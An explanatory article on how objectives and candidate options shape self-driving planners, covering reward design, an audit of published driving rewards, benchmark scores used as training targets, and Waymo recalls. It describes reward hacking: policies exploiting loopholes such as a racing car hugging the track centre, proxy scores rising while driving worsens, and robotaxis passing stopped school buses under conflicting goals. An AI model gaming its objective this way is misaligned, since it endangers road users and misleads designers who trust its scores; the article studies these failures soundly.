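# Objectives and options in self-learning driving systems: why the overall goal is hard to specify

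## What does a self-driving car aim at, and what does it choose among?

A learning driving system is software that drives a vehicle and gets at least some of its behaviour from training on recorded driving or simulated experience, rather than entirely from rules written by engineers. Robotaxis run on such software, as do the more advanced driver-assistance features in private cars. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports more than 200 million miles without a human driver in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

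A self-driving system decides what the car will do next many times a second. To do this, it needs a standard that separates better driving from worse, and some possible moves to judge by it. Both are harder to supply than they look. The *overall objective* is the complete standard of good driving, which nobody has yet written down. The *option set* is the set of moves the system can produce and compare before it acts, which is always much smaller than the set of things a car could physically do.

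### From sensors to a path

Traditionally, engineers built driving software as a chain of modules. Perception turns the readings of cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the scene, including vehicles, cyclists and lane edges. Prediction estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed, and a controller converts them into steering, throttle and brake. Each module has a clear job, so engineers have a fair idea of where to look when something goes wrong. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the trouble lies in how the modules fit together. A perception module may improve on its own benchmark in ways that barely help the planner, and the planner may work from a simplified summary that has lost details present in the camera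 image.

An end-to-end network merges the stages by learning the whole mapping from sensor readings to a driving plan. Training adjusts every part of the network to reduce the error in the final plan, so the perception part learns to keep the information that the planning part uses.

"End to end" no longer refers to a single design. In an interview quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov describes it as a training strategy, not an architecture. Waymo's own network is an example. According to the company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), it has one component for fast reactions, a vision-language model (a network that handles images and text together) for rare and puzzling scenes, and a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths. Waymo trains all of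 this end to end, then adds a separate onboard layer that checks the resulting paths. Tesla and the start-up Wayve present their systems as single networks. The companies still argue over these designs. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, warns that relying on one end-to-end system introduces risks. The Understanding AI article suggests that the designs probably differ less than either side admits.

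The dispute over how to build a self-driving system matters little to the question of objectives. Every design produces a path, and something made that path count as better than the alternatives.

### Where the objective enters

The system's *policy* is the rule that maps what it perceives to what it does, and is usually a neural network. Engineers shape a policy mainly in two ways, which introduce an objective at different places.

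*Imitation learning* trains a policy to reproduce recorded human driving. In the version that Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, set out, training adjusts the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

where $D$ is the collection of recordings, $s$ a situation in it and $a$ the action that the human driver took. The more probability the policy gives to the human's action, the higher the value. So the imitator's objective is likeness to human driving. The formula contains no term for collisions, the law or the passenger's comfort, and these count only as far as they showed in the behaviour of the people on the recordings. Behind a stopped van, an imitator does roughly what recorded drivers did behind stopped vans, well or badly. Guan and colleagues make a related point about the recorded path itself, which they call "not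 a universal optimum": it is what one driver did, once, in traffic that had developed in one particular way.

Tesla has made the strongest public case for getting the objective this way. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has said of the company's earlier modular software that "codifying human values was really difficult". Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports his example of a car deciding whether to briefly enter an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. He calls such choices "mini-trolley problems", and claims that a network trained on human data learns human values as well as how to steer. The approach has some merit, since no engineer has to specify how bad it is to drive through a puddle. But the claim comes from a company executive, with no test to support it. Dangerous situations are also rare, so recordings contain few examples of the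 driving where the stakes are highest.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial, usually in simulation. The policy acts, the situation changes, and a *reward function* gives a number to the result. Training then looks for the policy that maximises the expected sum

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The objective is now explicit, and somebody had to write it.

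Lu and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, regard reward design for driving as an open challenge, so they used a simple reward that covered only distance from other vehicles and from the road edge. For everything else, they relied on a weighted imitation term. They trained on more than 100,000 miles of driving from San Francisco. In the hardest scenarios, the combination had over 38% fewer failures (collisions or departures from the road) than imitation alone. Reinforcement learning without the imitation term also did worse than the combination, with more swerving and abrupt acceleration. The other vehicles in the simulation replayed their recorded movements and could not react, so the percentage can't be assumed to hold in live traffic. Still, adding the safety reward prevented some failures that occurred with imitation alone, while the reward by itself left out much of what makes driving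 tolerable.

### Choosing the highest score

An objective can also enter while the car is on the road. Many planners compare *candidate trajectories*, each of them one possible path over the next few seconds, with speeds. The planner gives every candidate a score and follows the best:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in A} S(a)$$

The car chooses the option $a$ in the set $A$ with the highest score $S(a)$. *SparseDriveV2* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) states the choice in this form and mentions closeness to human driving, safety and obedience to traffic rules as things the score may measure. In *PlanWAM* (2026), the set holds 64 candidates, and the network predicts six qualities of each, including comfort and collision avoidance, before ranking them. Some planners use a *cost function*, which is a reward function with the sign reversed, so *DSDNet* (2020), for example, picks the trajectory with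 the lowest cost.

For a network that outputs a single path, this comparison happens during training rather than on the road, and $A$ is whatever the network can produce.

$S$ is a *proxy objective*, the measurable thing that the system uses in place of the overall objective. The formula doesn't refer to the overall objective. If the same option in $A$ is best by both objectives, the car drives well, even if the other options are ranked differently. If the best options differ, the car chooses the wrong one and still gets a high score. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy score while doing worse by the overall objective.

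### A van in the lane

A delivery van has stopped and blocks the lane of a two-way street. The car behind it can wait, cross the centre line to go round, or squeeze past without crossing. In this example, each option's score is its progress, minus 5 for each traffic rule broken, minus $W$ times the risk of a crash, where the designers choose the weight $W$. The figures below are invented for easy arithmetic, and a crash at every thousandth van would be far too many for a real fleet, but the form of the score is realistic. The cost function of *LookOut* (2021) likewise rewards distance travelled and penalises collisions, rule breaches and discomfort.

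| Option | Progress | Rule breaches | Crash risk | Score, W = 500 | Score, W = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the centre line | 10 | 1 | 0.001 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Squeeze past | 10 | 0 | 0.03 | −5 | 7 |

The car crosses the line when $W$ = 500, but when $W$ = 100 it squeezes past, avoiding a minor breach at thirty times the crash risk. Its choice changes where $10 - 0.03W$ equals $5 - 0.001W$, at a weight of about 172. Above that weight the car never squeezes past in this street, so an engineer who watched it pass a hundred vans could not tell whether the weight was 180 or 500.

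Suppose the overall objective favours crossing slowly after a good look. Then 100 is a bad weight. But if the option set doesn't include squeezing, perhaps because the planner never generates paths that pass so close to an obstacle, the car with the bad weight compares 0 with 4.9 and correctly crosses. The flaw remains in the score but does no visible harm, because the car still makes the right choice.

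Suppose the weight is back at the good value of 500, but the car no longer has the option to cross. Waiting scores 0 and squeezing −5, so the car waits. A fraction of a second later it plans again, gets the same two scores and waits again, and it keeps doing this for as long as the van stands there. The score is sound, and the car is stuck because it lacks the option to cross. Adding a penalty of 6 for standing still would lower waiting to −6, below squeezing, and the car would take the dangerous gap.

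### Three diagnoses

Two possible causes of a bad choice are a *wrong objective* and a *missing option*. With a wrong objective, the car considers the good option and judges the risks correctly, but a worse option scores higher. The result is a *specification failure*, meaning harmful or unwanted behaviour that comes from the objective the system was given, not from a fault in carrying it out. With a missing option, the good move would have scored highest, but the planner never produced it.

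A *recognition failure* arises when the system misperceives or mispredicts the scene. Suppose $W$ is still 500 and all three options are available, but the car misjudges the gap beside the van and estimates the risk of squeezing at 0.003 when it is actually 0.03. Squeezing then scores 8.5, and the car chooses it. If the car instead perceives an oncoming vehicle that does not exist and raises its estimate of the risk of crossing to 0.02, the score for crossing falls to −5, and the car waits.

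An onlooker cannot tell whether a car squeezes past a van because its designers gave risk too little weight or because its sensors misread the gap. Similarly, a car that waits forever may lack a path round the van among its options, or it may be reacting to an obstacle that isn't there. To find the cause, one has to correct the risk estimate, add the missing option or change the weight, one at a time, and see which change restores good behaviour.

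Even so, a wrong objective and a missing option can be hard to tell apart. Designers who want to forbid crossing the centre line can raise the penalty for a breach to 10, which lowers the score for crossing to −0.5, or they can remove paths that cross it from the set of options. The car waits either way. Waymo describes a checking layer that tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and rejects any that fail, so it removes options for reasons that belong to the objective.

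### How specification became a research topic

The worry about giving a machine the wrong goal is older than self-driving cars. In *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) trace it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. He warned that if people start a machine they cannot effectively interfere with, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

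This problem became a topic for experiments with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which sorts machine learning accidents by where the process went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective. The designer may know the right one, but checking it often may take too much effort. Or the objective may be right, but the system may decide badly because of poor training data or a model that is not expressive enough. In the paper's main example, a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because its reward covers only the cleaning. The paper counts an objective as wrong if maximising it does harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. The car with $W$ = 100 has a wrong objective in this sense, because better sensors and more practice would only make it squeeze past more reliably.

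A year later, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) turned the distinction into a set of tests in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Agents moving about small grids could observe a reward function, but not the performance function that measured what the designers actually cared about. The paper called a test a specification problem if the two functions differed and a robustness problem if they matched. The two learning agents it tested became good at collecting the visible reward but did badly on the hidden measure. It noted that outside a toy world, even the designer has no access to the hidden function. Anyone trying to write down the overall objective of driving is in the same position. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the same two categories for tests of language models.

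Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Survey of Deep Learning Applications to Autonomous Vehicle Control* that a driving reward has to cover conflicting aims, such as keeping a safe distance, holding the desired speed and braking gently, and that the weights among these aims matter as much as the list. How serious this problem is remains in dispute. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that human preferences are too complex to codify, so AI systems always run on misspecified objectives. Yet they grant that most known cases of reward hacking have been benign and that designers can typically fix the objective. In the example of the street with the van, designers would need to change only one number, but someone would first have to notice that it was wrong.

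None of these schemes has an obvious category for failures caused by a missing option. The closest is the "insufficiently expressive" model in the classification of Amodei and colleagues. The gridworld agents could move left, right, up or down, and their designers knew that nothing else was possible, so a bad result had to come from the reward or from the learning. But a car's options are themselves a product of engineering and training, and they can lack the one move that the situation calls for.

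## Why is good driving hard to write down as a score?

The score for the car behind the delivery van had three terms, and changing one weight made the car dangerous. On a full drive, people care about many more things. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) lists progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience, and effects on everyone outside the car, including the agency that maintains the road. Designers have to measure each of these and combine the measurements into one number.

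### Measuring and pricing

Progress, measured as the share of the route completed, seems the easiest item to score, but two services with the same average progress can differ greatly in their value to passengers. Suppose one taxi service always drops its passengers halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average 50% progress, but most people would much prefer the second. Knox and colleagues, who give this example, suggest that the score should reflect what a drop-off point is worth to the passenger. That depends on facts the car rarely has, such as whether someone going to a pharmacy needs urgent medicine or a snack.

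Legal penalties and passenger comfort are also hard to score. Breaking the law can lead to a fine, time in court or even prison, and these have no common unit. A car that brakes late can frighten its passenger even if the stop was safe, and a count of collisions doesn't measure that fear.

Adding the terms together requires weights, which determine how much of one term offsets another. If a minute's delay costs one point and a crash costs 10,000, the score treats the delay as equal to a one-in-10,000 risk of a crash, whether or not the designer realized it. Knox and colleagues propose converting everything to money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-a-million risk of a death would cost $11.60. With similar prices for delay, fuel and discomfort, the terms could be added without further weights. Knox and colleagues knew of no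 driving system trained on such an objective. Converting to money also doesn't settle whose losses count, since the passenger gains the minute while a cyclist may bear the risk.

The right penalty for an action also depends on circumstances. Hard braking is unpleasant on an empty road but right when a child runs out, so a flat penalty on it can work against safety. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) identifies two published reward functions with such a penalty. Weather, local driving customs and the people nearby also change what good driving requires.

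Designers leave some parts of good driving out of the score. Amodei and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that leaving something out of an objective amounts to indifference about it. For example, a reward for progress alone gives the car no reason to avoid jolting its passenger.

### Rare crashes and steady rewards

A good driver makes steady progress and almost never crashes, so the score has to balance small, frequent gains against a very rare loss. Suppose a car earns one point per metre, loses $C$ points if it crashes, and earns nothing while parked. Driving then scores higher than parking whenever the car covers more than $C$ metres per crash. Even with a penalty of 1,000 points, a car that crashes once per kilometre scores as well as a parked one. Moving that break-even point to one crash per 2,000 km would require a penalty of two million points.

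Designers have a reason to set the penalty for a crash below its true value. A policy crashes constantly early in training, so with a huge penalty it may correctly learn not to drive at all, and then it never gets the practice it needs to improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives tolerably, or raising the penalty to its true value in stages as the driving gets better.

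Discounting reduces the penalty for future crashes even further. CIRL, a driving system from 2018, used a discount factor of 0.9 with ten steps a second. A crash three seconds away is 30 steps away, and $0.9^{30}$ is about 0.04, so the 100-point penalty for hitting a pedestrian counted as about 4 points. The same reward function gave 60 points for a tenth of a second at 60 km/h. With a factor of 0.99, the penalty would have counted as about 74 points. Nearly all the papers that Knox and colleagues examined used discounting, because it helps deep reinforcement learning to work. Few people would think of the discount factor as a safety setting, but it also determines how much a future danger counts now.

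### An audit of published rewards

Knox and his four co-authors, from Bosch, the University of Texas at Austin and Sony AI, audited how well researchers had handled these problems, and released a first version in 2021. They took every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they had found in top robotics and machine learning venues when they began, and added some from respected venues devoted to autonomous driving, for a total of 19. They picked ten of these arbitrarily for close study and wrote to the researchers to fill in missing details. The ten date from 2017 to 2020, so the results describe published research from those years and are not direct evidence about the systems companies run on the road.

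They then applied eight checks. In the journal version, a reward that fails any of the first five has a fault, and failing any of the last three is a warning. The 2021 version also treated failing the fifth check, on missing attributes, as only a warning.

The first check is for *unsafe reward shaping*. Shaping means giving points for behaviour that the designer expects to lead to good results, on top of points for the results themselves. It speeds up learning because the policy gets hints long before it reaches its destination. Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly did this, and two more arguably did. They rewarded overtaking or keeping to the middle of the lane, and penalised changing lanes, steering away from straight ahead or, in one case, having the turn signal on. Each hint is usually good advice but is wrong in some situations. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the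 car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Some shaping methods provably leave the best policies unchanged, but they require designers to keep the hints separate from the true reward. Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping, and none of them described such a separation.

The second check compares *preference orderings*. If practically everyone agrees that one drive is better than another, the reward should rank them the same way. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nine of the ten rewards allowed the comparison, and seven of those gave the crash a higher score. Four examples, with a safe arrival for comparison, show how far apart the totals can be:

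| Reward function | Crashes halfway | Stays parked | Arrives safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Intersection crossing (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

CARLA is a widely used driving simulator, and the first row is the reward from the paper that introduced it. As Knox and colleagues reconstruct it, the car earned one point per metre and lost 0.00002 points for being completely wrecked, the value of 0.02 millimetres of progress. Moving fully into the opposite lane cost two points, or 100,000 times as much as the wreck. (For LeTS-Drive's crash, the journal prints −515.71, but the reward's own formula gives about −2,342, which also fits the final result that the journal reports.)

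### From a reward to a crash rate

The third check applies to the two rewards that passed the second. It finds the *indifference point*, the crash risk at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score. If $p$ is the probability of arriving safely and $G$ the total reward for a drive, the point is where

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrives}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crashes})$$

The intersection reward makes the simplest example. The car loses 0.01 points for every 0.2-second step, loses 10 for a collision, and gains 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes four seconds, or 20 steps, which gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway gives −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. A car that never moves loses 0.01 in each of the 100 steps before the 20-second limit, for a total of −1. Then

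$$p = \frac{-1-(-10.1)}{0.8-(-10.1)} = 0.835$$

That is about five successful crossings for every crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long and the crash comes halfway through another, so the car covers 0.11 km per collision. Under this reward, a car that crashes that often scores the same as one that never sets off. For LeTS-Drive's reward, the strictest of the nine, the break-even distance is 1.02 km per collision.

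To compare the rewards with human driving, Knox and colleagues took police-reported crash rates for American drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group that drives the shortest distance per crash. They multiplied the risk by 37 to estimate the rate for drunk drivers of that age. None of the nine rewards required driving even that safe. Under LeTS-Drive's reward, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers and still count as acceptable. That ratio implies that the teenagers drive roughly 2,000 km per crash. By the earlier arithmetic, a reward of one point per metre would need a crash penalty of two million points to require driving as safe as theirs.

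The comparison is rough, but no plausible correction would close a 2,000-fold gap. Police reports miss many minor bumps that a simulator would count, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game. The results also depend on assumptions about each task. If the intersection car is allowed to wait 60 seconds, the limit for intersections with blocked views, and nothing else changes, staying put scores −3 and the break-even distance falls to about 50 metres.

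### Loopholes, omissions and trial and error

The fourth check is for *learnable loopholes*, which are unintended ways for a policy to collect reward. The standard example is driving in circles to earn points for progress repeatedly. Knox and colleagues found nothing so blatant in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had already noticed such behaviour and changed the reward. They did find a subtle case in the racing game, where the reward penalised distance from the centre of the track. Its designers reported that the cars stayed in the centre instead of taking the best line round the bends.

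The fifth check, for *missing attributes*, compares each reward with the list at the start of this section. All ten lacked at least one item, though Knox and colleagues say this judgement is highly subjective. The sixth check is for *redundant attributes*. For example, a reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs counts damage to the car twice. The eighth check is for a complete description of the problem, including the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a drive, which only one of the ten papers gave.

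The seventh, *trial-and-error reward design*, may explain many of the others. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used much the same process. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a policy, watched it drive, then adjusted the weights or terms and retrained until they were satisfied.

Tuning the weights this way can fit the reward too closely to one learning algorithm, one amount of training and one set of roads. The car may then behave in ways nobody saw during tuning if it trains for longer or drives in a new town. Knox and colleagues accept changes to the reward if watching the car drive has taught the designer something new about good driving, but they object to changes made only because the current algorithm learns better with them.

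At the time, they knew of no research on the consequences of this practice. Booth, Knox and colleagues later studied them in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), whose subtitle lists two dangers, overfitting and invalid task specifications. The parked-car comparison shows how a specification can be invalid even after careful tuning. Points for speed and a penalty for crashing both look sensible at any single moment, but when they are added up over the whole drive, the car that crashes scores higher than the one that stays parked.

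Later tools help with parts of the problem. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward's ranking of behaviours matches a person's, which is a general version of the second check. The measure can mislead if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) has software choose the scenes in which a designer tests a reward. In simulations where the right reward was known, this led to better rewards than choosing scenes at random or by apparent difficulty. In one revealing scene, the car under test crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars, a scene that a designer looking for hard cases would probably have skipped. Researchers have also begun to automate the tuning, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) cites systems that use language models to write and revise rewards.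 An automatic search can still overfit to its test conditions.

### Has practice changed?

Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed driving rewards a year after the journal version of the audit and found many of the same practices. Most papers added their reward terms together, and those that used weights generally tuned them by hand. The most common safety term was a fixed penalty for any collision, so a slow bump received the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Nine papers left out comfort, and none of the papers reviewed adjusted the reward to the driving context. The only method they found for validating a reward was the set of eight checks, which people have to apply by hand. Among other remedies, they suggest ranking the objectives instead of weighting them.

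They also repeat a warning from Knox and colleagues about a car stuck behind an obstacle. If the reward penalizes each moment of delay, a long enough wait adds up to a larger penalty than a collision. Under the intersection reward, this happens after 200 seconds, though the time limit ends every attempt well before then. However, the review is weak evidence that the practice continues, because it covers at least five of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues had already studied closely.

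A paper from March 2026 gives a more recent example. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving*, wanted a policy to learn from less simulated driving. They trained a network to predict how a scene will develop, so that the policy could practise on the predictions. Their reward at each step was

$$R = 1.0\,\Delta s + 0.1\,\frac{v}{80\text{ km/h}} - 1.0\,\frac{|y|}{w} + R_{\text{end}}$$

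where $\Delta s$ is the distance gained along the lane, $v$ the speed, $y$ the distance from the centre of the lane and $w$ the lane's width. The last term, $R_{\text{end}}$, is −40 if the car crashes or leaves the road, and a bonus of unstated size if it finishes the route.

On the second check, a car parked in the middle of its lane scores 0, while a car that drives 100 metres down the middle and then crashes scores at least 60. Discounting changes the totals but can't reverse their order, because the progress comes before the penalty. On the third check, the car earns one point per metre and loses 40 for a crash, so driving and parking break even at one crash every 40 metres. The bonuses for speed and for finishing shorten that distance. This reward is about 25 times more lenient than LeTS-Drive's from 2019.

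The reward also fails the first check, because its term for keeping to the middle of the lane is a shaping hint. A car that moves half a lane over to give a cyclist room loses 0.5 points a step, five times the most it can earn from the speed term.

Li and colleagues set out to compare learning methods, not to design a reward. They gave every version of their system the same reward, so the comparison can be valid even if the reward is poor. But their results show that total reward is a poor measure of driving. A version that used only camera images earned a mean total of 176.5 and finished the route in 17% of attempts, while the full system earned 217.2 and finished in 49%. The camera-only version earned 81% as much reward with about a third of the success rate. One paper can't establish what the field does in general, but this one shows that a reward with the faults found in 2021 was still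 in use five years later.

### Benchmark scores as rewards

Many recent planners get their reward from a benchmark instead. NAVSIM is a test built from recorded driving, in which a planner proposes a path for the next four seconds. As *FlowR2A* (2026) describes, a simulator follows the path in steps of a tenth of a second while other road users repeat their recorded movements. It then calculates the PDM score, named after a rule-based planner called the Predictive Driver Model. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) gives the formula, which can be written as

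$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{w_{EP}\,EP + w_{TTC}\,TTC + w_{C}\,C}{w_{EP}+w_{TTC}+w_{C}}$$

$NC$ stands for avoiding collisions, $DAC$ for staying on the drivable area, $EP$ for progress, $TTC$ for keeping enough time before a possible collision, and $C$ for comfort. Each lies between 0 and 1.

The multiplication removes one fault that Knox and colleagues found. In a sum, enough progress can make up for a crash, but here a collision can reduce the whole score to zero however far the car has driven. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) explains that the second version of NAVSIM does the same for driving in the wrong direction and running a red light. According to *Adaptive-WAM* (2026), that version also makes some allowance for context by cancelling a penalty if the human driver in the recording would have incurred it too.

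Even so, the score lets a planner accept some crash risk in exchange for more progress. A path with a 1% chance of collision loses only about 1% of its expected score. One planner, Qwen-Drive, weights progress, time to collision and comfort at 6, 4 and 2. Progress then makes up half of the average, so about two extra percentage points of progress would offset the 1% risk. If every four-second scene carried that risk, the car would crash about once every seven minutes on average.

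The progress term compares the planner's progress with that of PDM-Closed, a version of the rule-based planner that has full information about the scene (*DriveFuture*, 2026). In *TerraTransfer++* (2026), human drivers score 94.8 overall, with full marks for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, but only 87.5 for progress. PDM-Closed scores 99.9 for progress and 94.6 for avoiding collisions. So human drivers lose nearly all their points for covering less ground than a planner with a worse collision score. Some of PDM-Closed's collisions may not be its fault, since recorded traffic can't make room for a car that departs from the original path. Still, a planner can beat the human score by a meaningful margin only by getting further in the four seconds, whether the human was needlessly slow or sensibly cautious.

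Several systems are now trained on this score as well as tested on it. *FlowR2A* uses it to construct rewards, and *Driving on Registers* (2026) trains with the benchmark's default weights. *DriveFine* (2026) trains its planner by imitation, then by reinforcement learning in the NAVSIM simulator. This risks the problem described by Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. A planner trained on the PDM score should do well on it, so a high score is no longer much evidence that the planner drives well.

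To find out whether training on a score improves driving, one has to compare a planner before and after that training, using a different measure. *When the Score Becomes the Target* compares the imitation and reinforcement versions of several planners, including Qwen-Drive, using the released versions without retraining. It tests them on the two NAVSIM test sets and on a set of difficult scenes collected from another planner's failures. In a documented small-scale case of the problem, racing cars earned more reward by hugging the centre of the track, even though this was a worse line.

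### Can a crude reward still train a good driver?

The main argument for simple rewards is that they often work. Lu and colleagues added a reward with only two terms to imitation learning and cut failures in the hardest scenarios. Self-play, in which copies of a policy learn by driving among one another, has also produced robust drivers.

*Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct test, comparing three policies with the same network design, training data and random seed but different rewards. The *basic* reward subtracts 1 for a collision, for leaving the road or for running a red light. The *minimal* reward adds 0.2 for every tenth of a second in which the car makes progress, and subtracts 0.2 when it is off its route. The *complete* reward also covers comfort and speeding, and adds a penalty that grows as the time to a possible collision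 falls below 1.5 seconds.

The basic and minimal rewards do badly on the audit's checks. Under the basic reward, a car that never moved would get a perfect score of zero. Under the minimal reward, half a second of progress makes up for a collision. Yet the three policies reached accuracies of 96.7%, 97.3% and 97.4%, differences small enough to come from chance variation between training runs.

The rewards had a clearer effect on the networks' attention, meaning how much weight they gave to each part of the input. The minimal policy put 33.5% of its attention on the planned route, against 16.4% for the complete policy and 7.1% for the basic one. The complete policy gave other road users somewhat more attention than the minimal policy did, 5.6% against 4.2%. Benabdelouahad and colleagues describe this as a learned vigilance, present even when no danger was near. They found it in 16 of the 26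 scenes suitable for the comparison, and in those 16 the complete policy's attention to others was on average 151% higher. In the other ten, the difference was absent or reversed, so the average effect across all 26 scenes was smaller.

More attention did not clearly mean safer driving. In the 50 scenes used for the attention study, eight of the complete policy's runs ended early in a collision or off the road, and none of the minimal policy's did. Eight failures in 50 are hard to reconcile with 97% accuracy, unless those scenes were unusually risky or accuracy, which the paper doesn't define, measures something else. The basic policy ran in only three of the scenes and crashed in two. The experiment supports the claim that a crude reward can produce a competent driver in simulation, but less firmly than the three accuracy figures suggest.

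Such rewards work at all because a crash usually ends the drive, and with it the chance to earn more points. Under CIRL's reward, a car travelling steadily at 60 km/h can expect 60 points a step, which with a discount factor of 0.9 is worth $60/(1-0.9) = 600$ points in total. Losing those points is six times as bad as the explicit crash penalty of 100. The parked-car comparison leaves out this loss because it doesn't include the option of driving on safely. In the audit's figures, arriving safely always scored higher than crashing. Even a reward that ranks a crash above staying parked therefore favours a policy that arrives safely every time, if training can find one.

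Good driving is hard to score when the car has to trade risk against delay. The reward used by Li and colleagues has a discount factor of 0.997 and a crash penalty of 40. Suppose a car is waiting to pull out, and the rest of its drive is worth 100 points. If it waits ten steps for a safe gap, the drive is worth $100 \times 0.997^{10}$, or about 97. If it goes now and crashes, it loses the 100 points and receives the penalty of 40. Going now therefore scores better whenever the risk of a crash is below 3/140, or about 2%. With a penalty of 4,000, the limit would be about 0.07%. A car that took the 2% risk every time would still get through 50 such gaps without a crash about a third of the time, so a test of that size could easily fail to show the difference between the two penalties.

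## What happened when goals conflicted in robotaxis on public roads?

Robotaxi fleets drive far enough to reveal rare faults that a short test would miss. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a public recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. The report describes the defect, the number of vehicles, the events that led to the decision and the remedy. Waymo owns all its driverless cars, so its recalls usually mean a software update or a limit on where the cars may go.

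Waymo filed at least six recalls in 2025 and 2026. One, 25E034, covered 1,212 cars with software older than Waymo's 7 November 2024 release. The other five concerned cars that drove when they should have stopped, remained stopped or stayed out of an area.

| Recall | Filed | Cars | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084 | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on past stopped school buses | Software, November 2025 |
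| 26E026 | 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for floodwater but did not stop | Limits on operation (interim) |
| 26E035 | 17 June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones at speed | Software, June 2026 |
| 26E086 | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving (interim) |
| 26E087 | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Set off against a police officer's signal to stop | Software, September to November 2026 |

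### The school-bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing, and wait until the lights go off and the arm folds back. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars also had features to avoid impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This second goal is sensible for a robotaxi, since a car that stops in the wrong place can block a street. It also seems unlikely to conflict with the duty to wait, because a bus picking up children is stationary.

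The conflict appeared with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. In some encounters after that, a car correctly slowed or stopped for a school bus, but the new prediction method then indicated that the car might be holding up the bus or another priority vehicle. The older feature favoured moving out of the way, so the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo states that this feature was already present before the release and that the behaviour appeared only with the release.

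This can happen without anyone changing a goal, as in the following example with invented numbers. Suppose the car loses 20 points for passing a school bus with its stop arm out. If it stays, it loses 50 points multiplied by the probability that it is impeding a priority vehicle. The old prediction method estimates that probability at 0.1, so the car would lose only 5 points by staying, and it stays. The new method estimates it at 0.6, so the car would lose 30 points by staying, and it passes the bus. The car passes whenever the estimate is above 0.4. The weights were just as bad before the update, but nobody would have seen the effect as long as the predictions in front of school buses stayed below 0.4.

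Engineers could repair this imaginary car by lowering the prediction back to 0.1, which would hide the bad weights again. Or they could raise the penalty for passing the bus to more than 50, and then the car would stay even if it were certain it was in someone's way. Waymo's remedy resembles the higher penalty. The new software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying still for a school bus with its lights flashing or its arm out. The filing mentions other improvements around school buses, but no reversal of the change to prediction.

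Of the three diagnoses (a wrong objective, a missing option and a recognition failure), the missing option is easy to rule out, because the cars could stay still and many were already doing so. If a car wrongly predicted that it was impeding the school bus itself, that was a recognition failure, and a correct prediction would have kept it in place. But Waymo also mentions "another priority vehicle". If a city bus were waiting behind the robotaxi, the robotaxi would be in its way, and the old priorities could still send it past the children even though its prediction was correct. So the order of the goals was also wrong, and the prediction change exposed it. Waymo has not published how many of the incidents involved each kind of vehicle.

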